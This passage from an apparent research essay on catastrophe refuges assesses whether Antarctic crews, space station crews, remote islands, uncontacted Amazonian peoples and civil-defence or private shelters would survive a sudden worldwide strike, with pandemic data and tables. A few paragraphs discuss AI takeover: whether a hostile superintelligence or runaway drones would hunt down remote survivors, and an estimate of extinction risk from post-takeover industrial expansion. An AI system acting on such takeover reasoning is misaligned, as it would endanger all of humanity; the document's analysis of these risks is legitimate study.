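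As vaccines became available, the programmes moved from trying to keep the virus out to limiting the harm it did. Outbreaks became more common. At Argentina's Esperanza base, 24 people caught the virus in January 2022, and helicopters evacuated nine who were unvaccinated. By November 2022 it had reached about 10% of the staff at McMurdo and 20 of the 21 people at Dumont d'Urville. In small stations, shared rooms made it nearly impossible to keep the sick apart. Antarctica has no intensive care units, and evacuation is generally impossible in winter.

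All of these station outbreaks came during the summer season, from October to April. That fits Allen's finding about colds and suggests that the winter closure protects crews better than any procedure. Quarantine also needs warning. In 2020 the programmes had months to prepare, and whole countries that shut their borders also had time. A sudden strike would give no warning, and only crews already closed in for the winter would have any protection.

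### Crews in orbit

Adnkronos compares the isolation at Concordia to life on a space station, and the European Space Agency uses the base to study how people cope with such isolation. Crews in orbit are even smaller, normally seven people on the International Space Station and three on China's Tiangong, with more for a few days when crews change over. Together they equal about 1% of Antarctica's winter population.

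Space station crews live in sealed air, a barrier that no Antarctic station has. Their stores last months rather than years, and they depend on cargo ships from Earth for food, water, spare parts and propellant. Controllers on the ground also run many of the station's systems day to day. If those controllers stopped responding, the crew would have to decide fairly soon whether to return to Earth.

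Space station crews, unlike the winterers at the Pole, would have transport. Each crew keeps a spacecraft docked with a seat for everyone, and in an emergency it can undock and land without help. A normal return, however, relies heavily on controllers, who plan the descent, and on recovery teams, who wait at the landing site because people who have spent months in weightlessness often struggle to stand. Without recovery teams, the crew would have to get out on their own, perhaps at sea or far from shelter, and face whatever conditions had killed everyone else.

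## Remote islands and closed borders

Unlike the crews of submarines and polar stations, the people of remote islands form whole societies, with children, farms and some ability to feed themselves. Distance protects them, and officials can add to that protection by closing the coast to arrivals. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people worldwide.

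### The two Samoas

In November 1918 a steamer from Auckland brought pandemic influenza to Western Samoa, which New Zealand then governed, and officials let the passengers ashore. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reports that between 19% and 22% of the population died, the highest death rate on record for any country or territory in that pandemic. Neighbouring American Samoa, under a US governor, began a strict quarantine on 23 November and kept everyone on arriving ships under observation for five days before they could land. Influenza did not reach the territory until 1920, and there is no record of anyone dying of it then, in a population of about 8,000. At Western Samoa's death rate, more than 1,500 people would have died.

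The quarantine probably explains most of that difference, though scarce medical help and food shortages in Western Samoa during the epidemic made it larger. In December the Australian military used a vaccine there that contained only killed bacteria, because nobody yet knew that a virus caused influenza. According to Shanks (2018), in *The 'Influenza' Vaccine Used during the Samoan Pandemic of 1918*, it may have done some good, though nobody knows how. The virus that reached American Samoa in 1920 may also have been milder, but McLeod and colleagues found no good data on that.

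The same pattern holds across the region.

| Place | Quarantine | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | strict, 5 days | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | strict, 7 days | August 1919 | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | strict, 7 days | about January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | strict, 7 days, at Australian ports | July 1921 | under 10 |
| New Zealand | nothing systematic | about October 1918 | 7.4 |
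| Fiji | partial | 1918 | 52 |
| Tonga | none | 1918 | 42–84 |
| Tahiti | partial | 1918 | 100–190 |
| Western Samoa | none | November 1918 | 190–220 |

Tonga's range and the lower figure for Tahiti come from *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005). McLeod and colleagues give 840 for Tonga, presumably an error for 84. New Zealand had no systematic border control and still did far better than Fiji or Tonga, so wealth, crowding and earlier exposure to influenza must also have mattered.

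Fiji and Tahiti let passengers without symptoms land at once, and their quarantines failed. Most other countries that tried to keep out the 1918 influenza virus failed too. *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from 1918, explains that either the virus had already arrived or infected people who did not yet feel ill brought it in. Slow ships helped the places that succeeded, because an outbreak on board had often ended before the ship reached port, as *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* explains.

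No influenza was recorded in Fiji's remote Lau and Yasawa islands between 1918 and 1922. Quarantine also kept the disease out of Yerba Buena, an island off San Francisco, and parts of Iceland, according to *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations*.

New Caledonia initially avoided the virus because Australia held outbound ships for seven days before they sailed. Australia's rules also helped protect other Pacific islands that relied on its supply ships. These islands were far apart, but their safety depended on the same few ports, so a lapse in Australia could have exposed several of them at once. In 1921, ships from Sydney and Wallis Island brought the virus to New Caledonia.

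### COVID-19 on islands

Several Pacific island states closed their borders in early 2020 and had no local spread of COVID-19 for nearly two years or longer. In Kiribati this ended in January 2022, when 36 of the 54 passengers on a flight from Fiji tested positive. A volcano erupted in Tonga that same month, and an outbreak began there a few weeks later with two workers at the port where foreign aid was arriving. Tokelau, a group of atolls without an airport, was among the last places on Earth to report its first cases, in December 2022. By 2009 Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands were the only Pacific territories that commercial airlines did not reach, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*.

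The closures were expensive, but they saved many lives. Fiji's economy, which relied on tourists, shrank by about a sixth in 2020. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, reports 64.8 excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) per 100,000 people on islands, against 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally had weaker health systems. Policy mattered as well as geography. Places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal in 2020 and 2021, while the rest had 166.5 more.

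Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, studied China and the state of Western Australia to ask whether a refuge from a pandemic has to be an island. By 18 January 2022, China had officially recorded 9 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people and Western Australia 49, compared with 19,553 in the United States. One modelling institute estimated the true figures at 1,358 for China and about 98,600 for the United States.

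Western Australia is remote, with a long stretch of desert between it and the nearest big cities. China shares 22,457 kilometres of land border with 14 countries, and the pandemic began there. After two people crossed from Myanmar with the virus, China tested more than 280,000 local residents. Baum and Adams think both places succeeded against the virus because their governments could seal them off and their people had a strong group identity and a strong wish to keep the virus out.

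Western Australia and China both kept trading, which makes them "open" refuges in Baum and Adams's terms, while a "closed" refuge allows no contact with the outside. Western Australia kept its border shut for 697 days but went on exporting iron ore. In 2019–20 it was the only Australian state whose economy grew, though its tourism industry suffered badly. China's restrictions harmed residents more directly. In spring 2022 a lockdown in Shanghai was so strict that people ran short of food.

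Neither refuge lasted. The much faster-spreading Omicron variant entered Western Australia shortly before the state reopened in March 2022, by which time most people had been vaccinated. China dropped its policy in December 2022, and most of its population caught the virus within weeks. In an April 2022 postscript, Baum and Adams suggest that only a closed refuge might keep out something as infectious as Omicron. They concede that their cases give at most limited support to refuges in general, because both places isolated themselves only after the pandemic had started.

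### Boyd and Wilson's rankings

Before COVID-19, Matt Boyd, an independent researcher in New Zealand, and Nick Wilson, a public health physician at the University of Otago, studied which island countries would make the best refuges. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), they compared 20 sovereign states with more than 250,000 people and no land border. They rated each state in nine areas covering its location, population, resources and society, and averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.68 and Iceland 0.64, and ScienceAlert reports that no other country reached 0.50. Australia came first because it produces far more food and energy than it needs.

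Boyd and Wilson set the population threshold because they wanted refuges that could rebuild a technological society, which takes many kinds of expert. They accept that people on smaller islands might well survive unaided. The threshold excludes Tokelau and Pitcairn, which have few visitors and no airline. The ranking gives little guidance on which islands an attacker would be most likely to miss.

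Boyd and Wilson's second study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), ranked islands on 14 measures, including military strength and exposure to climate change. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again came first, followed by Japan and Cuba. Baum and Adams later collected COVID-19 figures for the top ten, which allow a rough test of the ranking.

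| Rank | Country | Official cases per 100,000 | Official deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia | 5,590 | 11 |
| 2 | New Zealand | 307 | 1 |
| 3 | Iceland | 13,724 | 12 |
| 4 | Japan | 1,505 | 15 |
| 5 | Cuba | 8,822 | 74 |
| 6 | Sri Lanka | 2,788 | 71 |
| 7 | Trinidad and Tobago | 7,217 | 228 |
| 8 | Malta | 12,437 | 98 |
| 9 | Jamaica | 3,790 | 85 |
| 10 | The Bahamas | 7,693 | 183 |

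These figures run to 18 January 2022. The four highest-ranked countries had the fewest deaths, but they are also rich, with good hospitals and high vaccination rates. The ranking predicted infections much less well. Third-ranked Iceland had the highest official case rate of the ten, partly because it tested so many people. If a disease killed most of the people it infected, the number of infections would matter far more than the quality of the hospitals. Judged by infections, only New Zealand looks like a refuge, and it had closed its border early and tightly.

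### Food without fuel

An island that keeps out a disease can still fail for lack of supplies. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, consider a sudden loss of sunlight, caused for example by soot from a nuclear war or by a huge volcanic eruption. Harvests would fall worldwide, though the surrounding sea would keep many islands from cooling as much as the continents. They judge Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient.

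Their worked example was New Zealand, which grows far more food than its people eat and gets most of its electricity from hydro, geothermal and wind power. Jehn and colleagues add that it makes its own nitrogen fertiliser and that its soils may hold enough phosphorus for years or even decades.

New Zealand, however, has made no petrol or diesel since its only oil refinery closed in 2022. From January 2025, importers had to hold at least 28 days' normal use of petrol and 21 days' of diesel. If the country cut its diesel use to a tenth of normal, 21 days' supply would last seven months, but that tenth would have to run tractors, milk tankers, fishing boats and the lorries that carry food to cities. Once the diesel ran out, the country would need a substitute. Jehn and colleagues note that plants which refine cooking oil could make biodiesel, and that wood can replace some fuel, but a country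 would need to plan for either before imports stopped.

Medicines would run out over a similar period, because New Zealand manufactures few of its own. People who need insulin would die soon after the last stocks ran out. Spare parts would last longer, but turbines, transformers and tractors need components that New Zealand does not make. Boyd and Wilson warn that failures could spread from one system to the next and cause a rapid breakdown of society, even if the country had enough food. In a University of Otago release about the study, the researchers said they knew of no national plan for such an event.

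Other well-placed islands would also run short, but of different things. Australia has coal, gas and a larger industrial base, but it too imports much of its fuel and medicine. Iceland has geothermal energy, but its economy is tiny and depends heavily on trade, so it could run out of almost everything else. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu grow large food surpluses and have little industry. Jehn and colleagues think that some people there could carry on a traditional way of life after a global catastrophe, because they would lose less if shipping stopped.

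These weaknesses affect whether an island could maintain modern technology much more than whether anyone there would survive. New Zealand has more than five million people. If nine in ten died in a breakdown, about half a million would remain, and the strike would still have fallen far short of complete coverage. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2019) puts the likely technology level of an isolated New Zealand at that of the mid-20th century, without advanced computers. That seems optimistic for the first few years, given how little fuel the country holds.

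### Turchin and Green's small islands

Turchin and Green surveyed islands of every size and think only a few of the world's roughly one million islands would make good refuges. Their ideal island is thousands of kilometres from any large settlement and preferably has no airport. It has fertile soil, fresh water, a source of energy, a harbour and a mountain at least a kilometre high, where people could escape the largest tsunamis. Between 100 and 1,000 people live on it, enough to avoid the worst inbreeding and few enough to govern easily.

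In a comparison of 15 islands and island groups, none clearly meets the population test. Those without an airport are empty or probably have fewer than 100 people, while those with thousands of residents can be reached by air, because a community large enough to last usually wants a doctor, a school and a way to reach the mainland. Tristan da Cunha in the South Atlantic, which the comparison leaves out, comes closer, with about 250 people and no airstrip.

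Turchin and Green's favourite is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. It has no airport, and a return voyage from Réunion takes 28 days. The main island covers about 7,000 square kilometres and has edible plants and animals, fresh water, fjords that could serve as harbours and mountains more than 1,000 metres high. Turchin and Green rate it as able to support itself, but its roughly 45 residents are research station staff who depend on supply ships for fuel, medicine and most of their food. They could hunt and fish, and their winter would be milder than in Antarctica, but they have no farming community to support them. Kerguelen also has no large trees, so people there could not easily build a ship and might never leave.

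Turchin and Green suggest storing seeds, books and data on the best islands, which would be much cheaper than building new settlements. They also propose building a bunker on an island or basing submarines there. The surrounding sea would protect people from lingering dangers such as disease, while the bunker or submarines would protect them from short, violent ones.

Their example of New Caledonia as a place where the 1918 influenza killed nobody needs correcting. New Caledonia escaped the virus in 1918, but McLeod and colleagues show that it arrived three years later.

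### When there is no warning

Every island that closed in time in 1918 or 2020 had warning that a disease was spreading elsewhere. Australia began its quarantine in October 1918, after influenza had swept Europe, and American Samoa closed after the epidemic had begun nearby. In early 2020 governments had weeks to act. Boyd and Wilson say their ranking left largely unexplored how quickly a country could close its borders, and they have urged New Zealand to rehearse doing so.

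Even a short delay in closing the border can matter. New Zealand had about 3.9 million visitors in 2019, or almost 11,000 a day. If only one visitor in 10,000 were infected, each day of delay would let in about one infected person on average. Governments also have reason to hesitate, because the International Health Regulations, the treaty on cross-border disease, generally discourage border closures, as Boyd points out in a University of Otago release. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, a cost-benefit study for New Zealand, found that a complete closure could be worth its cost in a very severe pandemic. The calculation assumes that closure has some chance of keeping the disease out. If the disease had spread everywhere before anyone noticed it, that chance would be close to zero.

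A closed border also stops only what travels with people and goods. Turchin and Green list migratory birds among the main weaknesses of islands, and H5N1 bird flu reached wildlife on the remote Kerguelen archipelago in late 2024. Quarantine would not protect against a loss of sunlight, a failure of trade or an attack by machines.

Turchin and Green are less pessimistic about AI in their work on islands than in their submarine paper, which treated a hostile superintelligence as unsurvivable. In 2019 they wrote that such an AI might not find it worth the effort to kill small groups in remote places, as long as they posed no immediate threat to it, though this could change with time. They also suggest that people on a distant tropical island might go unnoticed by runaway drones until the drones ran out of fuel or ammunition. Survival would depend on the AI's goals in the first case and on how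 long the drones could operate in the second, and the islanders would not need to close a border in either case.

If a strike comes without warning, an island's chances depend on how much contact it has that day. A busy island with daily flights always has a lot of contact. An island with four supply visits a year, each lasting a week, has no visitors on more than nine days out of ten.

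## Uncontacted and isolated peoples

The peoples whom outsiders call "uncontacted" do not rely on outside supplies, whereas even an island without an airstrip usually depends on a supply ship. They live mostly in the Amazon rainforest, hunt, gather or grow their own food, and avoid nearly everyone else. They seem to be the hardest people on Earth to reach.

### What "uncontacted" means

Most peoples called "uncontacted" have met outsiders at some point. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), the fullest survey so far, covers Indigenous peoples who know that outsiders exist but avoid them and have no permanent relationship with them. Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, Funai, similarly calls a group isolated if it has no permanent contact with the national population, according to Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na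 Amazônia*.

Anthropologists dispute the word "uncontacted" because it obscures these groups' history of contact with outsiders. In a 2008 blog post, Alex Golub argued that there were no "uncontacted tribes". In the western Amazon, rubber barons enslaved and killed thousands of people in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, and many of today's isolated groups are probably descended from those who escaped. Some Brazilian anthropologists therefore reject even the word "isolation" and speak of "refugees in their own land". Others say "peoples in voluntary isolation", a phrase that began with anthropologists in Peru and has entered international law.

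Most of these groups have metal tools, which they get by trading with other tribes, raiding villages or picking up what others leave behind. Some Indigenous neighbours plant gardens for them at the edge of their own villages, or leave out machetes, pans and bananas. These groups have far less contact with outsiders than the people of any island with a harbour, but few have none.

### How many there are

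Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 187 of them in the Amazon. Brazil has 124, Peru at least 28, Colombia 18 and Bolivia 13. Smaller numbers live in Venezuela, Ecuador, Paraguay, India, Indonesia and West Papua, which Indonesia rules but Survival lists separately. The national figures add up to 199 because some peoples live in more than one country.

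The researchers required strong evidence to include a group, such as tested first-hand accounts from at least two sources or government-verified evidence. Much of the evidence is indirect, such as abandoned shelters and gardens. In 1998 Brazil recognised a territory for a people whom no outsider had yet seen there.

The Brazilian government is more cautious. It recognised 114 groups but regarded only 28 as proven, Agência Brasil (2025) reported, and the proven total had risen to 29 by May 2026, according to Brasil 247 (2026). Two Indigenous rights organisations quoted by Brasil de Fato said that Funai's teams had confirmed only five of more than 80 groups under investigation since 2010. Excluding Brazil's unconfirmed groups would reduce the world total from 196 to about 100.

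Other counting choices would raise the total. Brazil counts each group separately, even when several probably belong to one people, so its isolated Yanomami make eight entries. Venezuela may have up to five isolated Yanomami groups, but they make one entry. Survival International says a consistent count of groups would exceed 196, and reports it has not yet confirmed could bring the total to as many as 225. Its estimate in 2000 was at least 70. The increase reflects better monitoring and more intrusion into the forests, and does not show that the population has grown.

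The number of people is much less certain. Researchers do not know the total, according to EBSCO's *Uncontacted peoples* (2025). The largest group in the survey, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750 people, and some groups have only a few survivors. If the average were 50, there would be about 10,000 people, or roughly one in 800,000 people alive. In *Brazil and Peru are failing uncontacted people*, the Indigenous leaders Cusurichi Palacios and Marubo write that half of the groups together include "tens of thousands" of people. That would require an average of at least 200 per group, which looks high compared with the sizes that Survival International gives.

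### Why they look so hard to reach

A disease carried by people or goods has few ways to reach isolated peoples. A strike that destroyed power grids, shipping or commercial farming would take away almost nothing they use. Unlike a submarine crew or an Antarctic station, a forest people with enough land does not depend on stored supplies that will run out.

A few people with these skills have survived for years alone or in a single family. Ngu Surira, a woman of Brazil's Cinta Larga people, lost her husband and most of her community in 1973 to infections from a settlers' town. She moved deeper into the forest, taught herself to hunt with a bow and raised two sons there. The three lived alone for more than two decades, until loggers arrived with bulldozers. Karapiru, a man of the Awá people in the eastern Amazon, escaped a massacre of his family in about 1977, then lived alone for some ten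 years and walked more than 400 miles (640 kilometres). Neither Karapiru nor Ngu Surira's family could have founded a new population alone, but no submarine or polar crew has lived so long without outside supplies.

Some peoples also defend their isolation. The Sentinelese, who live in India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands, have driven off visitors for at least 140 years. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed almost 230,000 people in 14 countries, struck their island early. Two days later, a coast guard helicopter crew flying over the island saw no sign that the islanders had been harmed, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at the helicopter.

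### Deaths after contact

People who have had little exposure to outside diseases have little immunity to them. The losses below, all reported by Survival International, include deaths from violence as well as infection.

| People | Region | Share who died | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Andamanese | Andaman Islands | over 99% since the 1850s | epidemics and colonial violence |
| Nambikwara | Brazil | over 90% | mostly flu, malaria, measles and tuberculosis |
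| Onge | Andaman Islands | 85% | colonial violence and disease |
| Cinta Larga | Brazil | about 80% in the 1970s | flu, other infections and attacks |
| Suruí Paiter | Brazil | about 75% in 1980–86 | measles and tuberculosis |
| Matis | Brazil | over half in the year after contact | introduced diseases |
| Nukak | Colombia | over half after the late 1980s | disease and violence |

Survival International is a campaigning organisation and has reason to choose the most extreme cases. Some of the percentages also rest on rough estimates of the population before contact. But the survey cites a broader 2014 study, by Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, as showing a similar pattern. Of the Brazilian Amazon peoples that survived contact, three quarters lost more than 80% of their population, which would leave fewer than 20 people in a group of 100.

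In 1981 Sydney Possuelo, who later ran Funai's department for uncontacted peoples, led a mission to contact Brazil's Arara people. He brought doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, and was determined that nobody would die. But diseases broke out, and people died. Experiences like this led Brazil to adopt a policy of no contact in the late 1980s.

The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill disputed that policy in *Science* in 2015, arguing that isolated groups were unlikely to last and that governments should make carefully planned contact with medical help on hand. Ten Indigenous organisations from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru replied in an open letter that the real threats were violence, invasion, theft of resources and racism. The Arara mission is evidence against Walker and Hill's confidence that contact can be safe, though medicine has improved since 1981.

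These epidemics usually left survivors, and some populations grew again. The Matis fell to 87 people and, about half a century later, number around 500. Others did not recover. The Jangil, another people of the Andaman Islands, all died after contact.

The evidence on COVID-19 is thinner. Survival International reports that Aruká, the last man of the Juma people, and Karapiru, the Awá man who had lived alone in the forest, died of it in 2021. Both had been in contact with outsiders for decades, and Karapiru was 75. Their deaths show that the virus reached remote Amazonian communities, but not that it reached any group still in isolation.

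### Intruders

Survival International finds that outsiders threaten the land of 99% of the groups whose situation it could assess. Logging threatens 64% of them, mining 41%, drug trafficking 32% and farming businesses 23%, and many groups face several of these at once. Missionaries target about one group in six. Survival International, a campaigning organization, forecasts that more than 90 groups could disappear within ten years if governments and companies do nothing about the threats.

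Neighbours provide much of the protection for isolated peoples. In the eastern Amazon, patrols of the Guajajara people have closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads that existed when the patrols started, and attackers have killed six patrol members. The isolation of the uncontacted Awá who share this forest depends on the actions of both the patrols and the loggers, which the Awá cannot control.

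On 16 November 2026 about 20 of these Awá, including children, approached a government post and a Guajajara village. They asked for food, took yams and went back into the forest, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). Survival International had earlier estimated that around 100 Awá remained uncontacted, so the visitors may have been a fifth of them. Diario de Pernambuco's *Indígenas isolados há décadas aparecem em aldeia no MA pela 1ª vez* (2026) reports that neighbours described the children and old people as noticeably thin, and that local chiefs had the reserve closed to outsiders for fear of infection.

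Nobody has established why they came. Rao (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, thinks habitat destruction is the likely cause. Superinteressante cautions that no one has diagnosed malnutrition or shown that food was scarce, and that the Guajajara and the Awá could not understand each other's language. If hunger did drive them out, damage by outsiders to their forest had left them short of food even though they did not rely on trade or fuel.

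Loggers and miners could carry a disease into the forest in the first days of a worldwide strike, so the groups under most pressure from them would be the most exposed to infection. If the strike killed the loggers and miners too, the pressure on the land would ease, and the groups that had escaped infection might be safer than before. Survivors fleeing into the forest from elsewhere could then become the main danger to these groups.

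### Could one catastrophe kill all of them?

Beckstead judges that it would be "very challenging" for a global catastrophe to kill all of these peoples at once, because they are far from outside diseases and do not depend on modern technology. He offers this as an intuition, and only about catastrophes in which purpose-built refuges could help. He uses it partly to argue that such refuges would add less than their supporters hope. He also doubts that isolated groups would rebuild an industrial society, even if they survived.

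He wrote when the usual estimate was just over 100 groups, and the higher count of 196 seems to strengthen his case. If each group had an independent 10% chance of escaping a strike, the chance that none escaped would be about one in 900 million. But their chances are not independent, because 187 of the groups are in the Amazon. A disaster that made that region uninhabitable would remove most of them together, and the remaining nine would provide much less protection.

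Beckstead allows two exceptions for disease. Somebody determined to kill everyone might make a special effort to reach isolated groups, or a disease might reach them without a human carrier. Refusing contact keeps out only what people bring, and harm can also arrive through the environment. Malaria, which mosquitoes carry, was among the diseases that killed the Nambikwara. A Guajajara leader says that ranchers' pesticides pollute the water the Awá drink, and bird flu has reached the wildlife of remote Kerguelen. All of these cases were local or regional, however, and nothing on record has reached every isolated group. The exceptions are therefore real gaps in Beckstead's argument, but these cases don't show that anyone could exploit them.

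It is harder to judge whether isolated peoples would survive a loss of sunlight. Beckstead points out that they live somewhat as our pre-human ancestors did, and that those ancestors survived many huge volcanic eruptions. But he concedes that hunter-gatherers without large food stores might have trouble in a global food crisis. Such groups can start looking for other food at once, though they cannot live on stored grain through a bad year.

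Beckstead's judgement does not cover climate change, which he puts among the dangers that damage the environment for so long that refuges are of little help. Survival International calls the changing climate and the loss of species a particularly acute threat to people who live directly from their land. In the past, a nomadic group could move when game or water failed, but many groups now live in forest surrounded by ranches and roads. A warming climate could weaken most of them together over decades, because they depend on the same forest, but it would not kill them in a single strike.

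His claim is therefore strongest for a sudden strike, the case that matters most to complete coverage, and weakest for slow damage. Ryan Greenblatt, in estimating deaths from an AI takeover, similarly attributes most of the risk of extinction to later industrial expansion rather than to an attack. Profit-making activity already threatens 96% of the groups in Survival International's assessment, though hardly any of it is meant to kill them.

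### People as insurance

Beckstead lists isolated peoples among the groups that already partly serve as refuges. Describing them as possible survivors places no demands on them. The objection arises when others count on them, because that makes one people's refusal of contact a safety measure for everyone else.

Uncontacted peoples never agreed to serve as a safeguard against a worldwide strike, and nobody can ask them. International standards require the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples to projects that affect their land. Survival International argues that uncontacted peoples cannot give such consent, because seeking it would violate their right to refuse contact and could kill them. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, has suggested stocking a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers" and subsistence farmers. Only people from contacted communities could consent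 to such a plan.

The risk is also unfairly distributed. Loggers, miners and traffickers from the societies that would benefit from the insurance are making these groups less likely to survive. A planner who relied on the groups might use their existence to justify spending less on protecting everyone, including them.

A defender of the insurance view can answer that it recommends what Indigenous organisations already want, protecting the land and staying away. But the two aims agree only while a group wants to remain isolated. If it chose to settle near a clinic, it would be less useful as insurance, and anyone who had counted on it for that purpose would have a reason to discourage the move. Possuelo holds that the people themselves should decide whether contact ever happens. After the Awá came out for food, Brazil's Ministry of Indigenous Peoples likewise said that its policy was to protect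 their right to stay isolated and to decide for themselves whether to establish relations with outsiders.

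## Bunkers, shelters and purpose-built refuges

Bunkers are built as a safeguard, a role uncontacted peoples never agreed to. Switzerland and Finland alone have shelter places for almost 14 million people, over a thousand times the 10,000 or so who may live in uncontacted groups, but nearly all of those places are empty on an ordinary day.

### Civil-defence shelters

Swiss law has required shelters in new buildings since the 1960s, though people who build single-family houses usually pay a fee instead. The Federal Office for Civil Protection counts about 370,000 shelters, with room for around nine million people, roughly the whole population. Beckstead cites a 1986 manual according to which Switzerland already had blast shelters for more than 85% of its citizens.

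Finland's interior ministry counted 50,500 shelters in 2023, with room for 4.8 million of the country's 5.6 million people. Owners of large residential buildings must provide a shelter. Some of the biggest shelters are cut into the rock under Helsinki and serve as swimming pools, car parks and sports halls in peacetime.

A standard Swiss shelter must withstand a blast pressure of one bar, which is about ten tonnes on every square metre and far more than an ordinary house can take. Thick concrete shields the occupants from radiation, and a filter cleans the incoming air. The most common Finnish type meets a similar standard. These shelters protect people who are some distance from an explosion. Beckstead repeats a newspaper's claim that Swiss shelters can survive a 12-megaton explosion 700 metres away, which cannot be right. A shelter that close would be inside the fireball, since the slightly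 larger 15-megaton bomb that the United States tested at Bikini in 1954 made one about seven kilometres across.

Finland and Switzerland planned their shelters mainly for war, so the shelters suit short stays. Radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is around a thousandth of its level at one hour. By then most people could leave, at least for short periods. Occupants bring their own food. Finland advises households to keep at least three days' supplies, and Switzerland about a week's.

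Beckstead gives a much longer figure for Switzerland, 4.5 months of food and basic fuel stored in the bunkers. This figure probably refers to the national reserves, which importers have to hold in ordinary warehouses and tanks. A family in a shelter under its apartment block would have to go outside to reach them.

Neither Finland nor Switzerland could fill its shelters immediately. Finnish owners have 72 hours to get a shelter ready after the authorities order it. Swiss owners have about five days, because many people use the rooms as cellars.

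### Government bunkers

Continuity-of-government bunkers are meant to keep a state's leaders alive and working through a nuclear war. Beckstead lists nine countries that have them: Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Norway, Russia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American government spent billions of dollars on its network during the Cold War, and the network's full extent is still secret. According to one report Beckstead cites, even members of Congress cannot get all the details of the plan.

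The best-known American sites, such as Cheyenne Mountain and Raven Rock, have appeared in books and newspapers for decades. There may be others that nobody outside the government knows about. The bunker for Congress in West Virginia stayed secret for some thirty years, until 1992.

The occupants of government bunkers would be officials and soldiers, picked for their jobs. Beckstead doubts that they would have a suitable balance of men and women to start a new population, and notes that the Mount Weather bunker began as an all-male facility. Unlike civil-defence shelters, some of these bunkers have staff at all hours. But the staff work shifts and go home, so until the bunker is sealed they can catch the same infections as everyone in the nearest town. By 2008 the operators of the American bunkers had started to consider pandemic influenza as well as nuclear war.

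### Private shelters and the AI industry

Companies also sell shelter places to the public. Radius Engineering had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, about a third of them around Washington, and estimated that 10,000 people on three continents had access to one. It advertised models that would keep 8 to 200 adults alive for six months to five years, though nobody has tested a five-year stay. Another American firm, Vivos, said in 2012 that it had 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places, and promised a year of food and a store of frozen sperm and eggs. Beckstead takes all these figures from the companies, which had an interest in making them sound impressive.

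Several people who lead AI companies have made similar preparations. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025) collects earlier reports about them. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. No such bunker is publicly known. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has been building an underground space of about 5,000 square feet (460 square metres), which he calls a "little shelter", on his estate in Hawaii.

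Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land in California he could fly to. Dupré treats this as preparation for an AI disaster, though Altman was speaking six years before ChatGPT's release. Altman's plan depends on having time to reach an aircraft.

In September 2026 some employees of the AI company Anthropic were scouting remote properties for private refuges, according to The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026). Despite its headline about technology workers buying bunkers, the article describes only a search for land and names no source. It also reports that foundations linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building bunkers there, in case a catastrophe killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. They never carried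 out the idea.

These reports show that some well-informed people are afraid, but they are weak evidence about who would survive, since private shelters have much the same weaknesses as public ones.

### Why most shelters would miss a sudden strike

| Shelters | Places | Inside on an ordinary day | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss civil defence | about 9 million | almost nobody | about a week, from home |
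| Finnish civil defence | 4.8 million | swimmers and drivers, with the doors open | 3 days or more, from home |
| American government | secret | some staff | secret |
| Radius Engineering | about 10,000 | probably very few | 6 months to 5 years, by its own account |
| Vivos | 6,000 planned | probably very few | 1 year |

A shelter's usefulness depends most on warning time. Beckstead worries that even officials with a bunker might not reach it after hearing that missiles were on the way. An intercontinental missile takes up to about half an hour to arrive, and an undetected strike would allow less time. An owner who spends two weeks a year at a private shelter has a one in 26 chance of being there on a random day, and even then, without warning, would have no reason to have shut the door.

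A few days' notice would let many more people reach shelter. If one in a thousand Swiss shelter places were filled in time, about 9,000 people would be behind concrete, more than the crews of all the missile submarines on patrol.

Signs mark civil-defence shelters because the public has to know where they are, and companies advertise their own shelters. Secrecy would keep out desperate neighbours as well as enemies, but shelters for millions of people cannot be kept secret, and the few secret sites hold few people.

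Food limits how long people can stay in a shelter. A week's supplies can get them through a blast and the worst of the fallout, and a year's can get them through most epidemics. Neither is enough if the danger lasts ten years or an attacker is still there when they come out. This limit matters less to whether the first strike succeeds, because anyone alive in a shelter when the strike ends is already a residual survivor.

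### A hundred people in a mine

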